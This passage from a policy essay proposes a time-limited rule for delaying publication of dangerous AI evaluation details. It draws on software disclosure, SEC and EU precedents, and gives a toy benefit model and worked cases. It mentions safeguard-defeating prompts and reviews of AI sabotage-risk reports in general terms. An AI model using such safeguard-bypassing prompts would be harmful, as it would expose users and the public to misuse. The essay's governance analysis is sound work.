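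This solves the problem of whom to tell, which software researchers rarely face. But it is designed mainly to give officials early warning and is less useful for deciding when the public should know.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of problems. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes at every major developer, legal protection for outside researchers who follow the rules, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer. The shared system is similar to the central body that Longpre and Appel suggest.

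AI companies have mostly adopted the procedure for flaws in ordinary software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy that June for flaws the company finds in other people's products. The current version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), includes flaws that AI agents discover. Anthropic's equivalent covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software, and a separate policy covers reports about Anthropic's own systems. Executive Order 14409 provides for a federal clearinghouse, also for software vulnerabilities.

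Reporting on AI capabilities is more fragmented than reporting on software flaws. California and the EU's AI Office receive confidential reports from developers, but neither requires anyone to warn the hospitals or software makers potentially put at risk by a new model. Developers can give such warnings voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but they choose whom to include.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

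Coordinated disclosure works well for a weakness in a closed model's safeguards. The developer is the obvious party to tell. It can change the safeguards on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, so it should usually need less time than most software makers. But its fix may block one dangerous prompt without blocking similar ones, so the evaluator should test the fix before publishing the prompt.

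If the model is open-weight, the developer can't repair the copies that people already have. In a similar situation, when a maker said it would not fix a flaw, Project Zero's earlier rules had the team publish the details immediately, since there was no fix to wait for. Immediate publication would be too risky for a prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon, because the prompt could stay dangerous for years. It makes more sense for a score or a general warning, because users of the model need that information and waiting would not make it safer to publish.

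A general skill at hacking is even harder to handle, because it has no single fix and an evaluator can't privately warn everyone it threatens. Sharing with even a small group causes problems. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

The length of the delay depends mainly on how long the maker needs to write a fix in the case of a software flaw, and on how long attackers will have to wait for access in the case of a general capability. The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 fall within the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured. A 12-month delay, the Frontier Model Forum's example for vulnerability details, would therefore be far too long for a warning to defenders.

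Evaluators have an advantage over people who report software flaws because they publish only about 11 reports a month, by the Belfer Center's count. They and developers can still discuss which details of a report are dangerous and who could act on them. Silvanovich explains that Project Zero can no longer negotiate over each flaw because it now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

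Some dangerous capabilities can also be countered outside the model, in a way that works much like a patch. For example, if an evaluator finds that a model can guide someone to a pathogen through orders for certain pieces of DNA, the companies that make DNA to order could add those sequences to their screening. The evaluator could tell them privately, agree on a date and publish a general description once the screening was in place. The model would be just as capable, but an attacker would find it harder to obtain the materials.

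## What would a defensible delay rule contain?

A defensible rule would delay only the details that an attacker could use directly, normally for no more than 30 days, and only if someone will use that time to reduce the danger. The evaluator would publish everything else at once, with a notice that some details have been withheld. The table sets out one such rule.

| Element | Proposed rule | Main alternative |
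|---|---|---|
| What may wait | Elicitation techniques, transcripts and specific weaknesses | The whole result |
| Trigger | Publishing the detail would help attackers, and a named party can reduce the danger meanwhile | A score above a danger threshold |
| Who decides | The evaluator, using criteria published in advance | The developer or a government agency |
| Who is told meanwhile | People who can reduce the danger | A standing list of trusted organisations |
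| Maximum length | 30 days | Until the danger has passed |
| Extension | One, of up to 30 days, if an independent reviewer agrees | As many as the original decision-maker wants |
| Published at once | The notice, risk judgement, scores and caveats | Nothing |

### What may wait

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international group of government testing bodies, recommends openness by default but lists three things evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, insights from attacking a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might use for training.

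A delay rule should not cover test questions. Evaluators keep them private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested, and that remains a problem for as long as the test is in use. An evaluator should say that it is keeping the questions private and explain how it wrote and checked them.

The rule shouldn't cover trade secrets either. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) redacted some text because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and publishing it had too little public benefit. Both can be good reasons to redact, but a 30-day delay doesn't protect a trade secret. If a company doesn't have to say which reason applies, readers may assume it is withholding text for public safety when the reason is commercial.

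### What triggers a delay

American public companies must disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Attorney General can delay disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Department of Justice (2023) explains that the main question is whether the *disclosure* is dangerous, which is much rarer than a dangerous attack. It expects that companies can usually describe what happened in terms general enough to be safe.

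An AI rule should make the same distinction. A model's ability to break into hospital networks is alarming, but that isn't a reason to withhold its score unless publishing the score would help someone carry out such an attack. A rule triggered by high scores would also delay only the bad news, so people could infer from a delay that a model was dangerous.

The European Union has a stricter test for reports of software flaws that attackers are already using. A manufacturer reports the flaw to a national response team, which normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the team delay sharing the report if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, limits on how recipients handle the report wouldn't reduce those risks enough, and one of four conditions is met. One condition is that the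 manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protection ready within 72 hours. If the manufacturer misses that deadline, the team must share the report.

These European delays withhold information from other governments' experts, not directly from the public. But two parts of the test would work well for AI: considering milder restrictions first, and tying the delay to a specific protective step that someone has promised to take.

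A delay rule should set its criteria before anyone sees the result. When Stelling and colleagues assessed one developer's commitment to publish evaluation results, they wanted the company to specify its redaction criteria in more detail and in advance, to limit its discretion.

### Who decides

The evaluator is the best choice to decide on a delay in ordinary cases, because it knows the result and usually has less to gain from hiding it. The developer knows the model best but has commercial reasons to wait. Officials may know about threats that nobody else does, but the CAISI halt showed how easily a government can leave a pause without an end date. Developers and officials could still ask for a delay and give their reasons.

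Under both cybersecurity rules, one party makes the request and another decides whether to grant it. In the American system, the company or a government agency asks for a delay and the Attorney General decides. On the European reporting platform, which opened in September 2026, a manufacturer can ask to hold back part of a report, but the national response team decides whether to accept, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). A government institute that tests models would be deciding about its own report, so any delay should require an outside reviewer's approval.

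If nobody decides on a delay request in time, the evaluator should publish. Under the American rule, a company still has to disclose on schedule while it waits for the Attorney General to answer its request for a delay or an extension, according to the law firm Skadden (2023). Without this provision, an official could delay publication by leaving a request unanswered.

A law banning all evaluators from publishing would face serious free-speech objections, so the rule fits better in contracts between developers and evaluators and in government institutes' own policies. State legislatures could also add an end date to the redactions their AI laws already allow.

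### Terms for the contract

In their September paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure. Developers would probably accept complete silence most readily, but outsiders would learn nothing. A bare statement that a review took place could falsely reassure people. A summary would give the main findings and the limits on the evaluators' access, and a detailed report would add the methods and evidence.

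They recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would see each report first and have a limited time to point out errors and request redactions. It could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

Most of these terms would suit a delay rule, but the quarterly schedule is too slow for an urgent result. A flaw found on the first day of a quarter could go unreported for three months.

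Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. They think it could encourage companies to take part, but it would reduce a detailed report to a bare statement. A delay rule can't include such a clause, because the developer could use it to turn a 30-day delay into indefinite withholding. The terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI came close to such a clause, since OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

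METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outsider can check redactions. METR read the full text of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages redacted from the public version. It considered what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had fairly weighed them against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property, but METR judged one of them only commercially sensitive. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving public understanding, though part of one passage could have been public.

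Anthropic also gave METR information that had never been in the report, and METR's check didn't cover whether leaving it out was appropriate. A developer could avoid scrutiny by leaving an awkward fact out of the draft instead of redacting it later, so reviewers should also be able to say when the report omits something important that they learned privately.

### Who hears early, and for how long

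Early warning should go to those who can reduce the danger, such as the developer, a software maker or the companies that screen orders for DNA. A standing list of trusted organisations is quicker to use, but it gives the information to people who don't need it and makes a leak more likely. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails that record who opened which files. These would help trace a leak.

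The public should eventually learn who received the results before they were published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators give a timeline from the test to its release and list which audiences received the results at each stage. Readers could then see whether a company's investors or customers received the results before hospitals did.

Thirty days is a judgement call, but it matches the deadline Anthropic will soon use for the most serious software flaws. It is also short compared with the four to seven months open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

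Extensions should become harder to get as a delay grows longer. Under the American rule, the Attorney General can delay disclosure for up to 30 days, then for up to another 30. A final extension of up to 60 days requires extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security, so a risk to public safety alone is no longer enough. After those 120 days, the decision passes to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Changing the decision-maker is a good idea because someone who has already approved a delay may be reluctant to admit that it isn't working.

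The European rule is a worse guide to how long a delay should be. Some of its delays last until a fix or other protection is available. That may be reasonable for a software flaw, but an AI model's general skill at hacking may never have a fix.

### What the public learns on the first day

When a European manufacturer gets permission to withhold details from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the agency still learns immediately that there is a report, in general terms which product and what kind of attack it concerns, and that someone has cited security grounds for withholding the rest.

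An AI evaluator could publish a similar notice. It would name the developer, the type of test and its dates, and state what kind of detail the evaluator is withholding, why, who decided and when the delay ends. For example, a notice might read, "We tested this model for hacking ability from 1 to 5 March. We are withholding the set-up until 4 April while the developer strengthens its safeguards."

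The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld text, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so readers could later check that nobody had changed the text.

### A simple model of the benefit

Suppose an evaluator withholds a detail for T days. The net benefit of waiting, compared with publishing immediately, is

B(T) = A·r(T)·(1 − L(T)) − c·T

Here A is the harm that immediate publication would add, and r(T) is the share of that harm that defenders can remove by day T. L(T) is the chance that the detail has leaked to attackers by day T, and c is the harm from each day that people who need the information go without it.

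The table uses invented numbers, with A = 100.

| Delay | r | L | Net benefit if c = 1 | Net benefit if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 | 0.1 | 22 | 33.2 |
| 30 days | 0.6 | 0.2 | 18 | 42 |
| 180 days | 0.7 | 0.7 | −159 | −15 |

With c = 1, the 30-day delay is worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 − 30 = 18. The 180-day delay is worth 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 − 180 = −159. In the extra 150 days, defenders remove only a little more of the harm, while a leak becomes likely and each day subtracts another 1 from the delay's value.

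As the last column shows, publishing the warning and the scores immediately reduces the harm from each day of waiting, because defenders then lack only the details. That makes 30 days better than 14 in this example, though 180 days is still too long.

If defenders can't use the time, r = 0 and the net benefit is −c·T. A 30-day delay with c = 1 has a net benefit of −30. The full harm of 100 still occurs a month later, and people go without the information until then. This is why the proposed trigger requires a named party who can reduce the danger.

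The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It assumes that a leak cancels the whole benefit of waiting. That is too pessimistic if the leak comes after most of the fixes, and too optimistic if attackers see the leak and defenders don't.
- It gives no credit for postponing harm, which could be valuable if the detail will soon be out of date.
- It treats the daily cost as constant, although information is often worth most in the days around a model's release.
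- It ignores the effect of the deadline on defenders, who may work faster if they know when publication is coming.

The model's biggest weakness is that nobody has good estimates of A or r, so it is more useful for comparing delays than for calculating the right number of days.

### Objections from developers and security officials

Developers worry that outside evaluators will expose their intellectual property, damage their reputation or create legal trouble. They could respond to a strict rule by giving evaluators less access, and the interruption to UK AISI's access in 2026 showed how quickly a developer can withhold a model. The rule reduces this risk by letting developers protect trade secrets separately and correct errors before publication. It can't protect them from an accurate but embarrassing finding, so some may still refuse to take part. If the main evaluators all used the same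 terms, developers would find it harder to seek out a lenient one.

Security officials could object that even a short notice can be dangerous. The Department of Justice warns, for example, that disclosing a cyberattack might expose a confidential source, alert criminals to an operation against them, or undermine repairs to a critical system by revealing that its owner knows about the attack. Few AI evaluations involve a live operation, but an evaluation might find a flaw that criminals are already using while the police are tracking them. The rule could let officials postpone the notice itself for up to seven days if they give the independent reviewer a written reason.

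They could also argue that an evaluator isn't qualified to judge threats to national security. That is often true, and it is a good reason to choose a reviewer who is cleared to examine secret evidence. It doesn't justify a delay that has no end date or that nobody outside the agency can question.

### The rule in four cases

Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that an unreleased model is much better at hacking than any earlier one, and the developer plans to release it on 15 April. The evaluator should publish the scores and risk judgement as soon as it has checked them, because attackers can't use the model yet and defenders get about six weeks to prepare. It can leave out the product's name and launch date, which defenders don't need. It should report any new software flaws found in testing to the software's makers under the usual disclosure deadlines. It can withhold the set-up that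 drew out the model's full ability until 31 March while the developer strengthens its safeguards, or until 30 April if the reviewer agrees.

Publishing results early for an unreleased model tells thieves which company has a model worth stealing. Outsiders also can't test the model to check an alarming claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic over this second problem when it withheld a model from the public. She pointed out that the company hadn't compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how many false alarms the model raised. An evaluator should include both in a report on an unreleased model.

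A harder case is a trial showing that a model greatly helps novices make a dangerous virus, with no apparent fix. The evaluator should first check whether a fix exists. The developer of a closed model may be able to block the topic, and DNA companies may be able to screen for the necessary materials. If either would help, the 30-day rule applies. If nothing would, r = 0 and a temporary delay only postpones the harm.

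The evaluator must then either publish the virus method now or withhold it indefinitely, and withholding it is probably right. If the evaluator never publishes, the harm comes only through a leak, so the net benefit is A·(1 − L) − c·T. With A = 100, a leak chance (L) of 0.5 and a daily loss from withholding (c) of 0.01, the net benefit is still 40 after 1,000 days. These numbers are invented too, but the daily loss should be low because few people need the method to protect themselves. The evaluator should openly call this indefinite withholding, and an independent reviewer should reconsider it every six months.

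Legislators and health officials still need to know the finding, so the evaluator should publish the risk level and roughly how much the model helped, without naming the virus. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators may also want to keep the exact subfield of biology private and describe the participants only in general terms.

A finding that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability should come out at once, with its method, so that outsiders can check it. Even a run of failures can be weak evidence. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but noted that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section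 in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported another reassuring conclusion, that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR could make these criticisms publicly because Anthropic had published its reasoning.

Evaluators should also immediately publish results, including the model's name, for an open-weight model that people can already download. Because the developer can't repair existing copies and outsiders can run similar tests, r(30) might be only 0.1 and L(30) as high as 0.9. With A = 100 and c = 1 as before, a 30-day delay is then worth 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 − 30 = −29. If an evaluator finds a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, it could withhold the prompt for 30 days so that companies that run the model for customers can block it on their servers. If the prompt produces instructions for a biological weapon,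 the evaluator should withhold it indefinitely.
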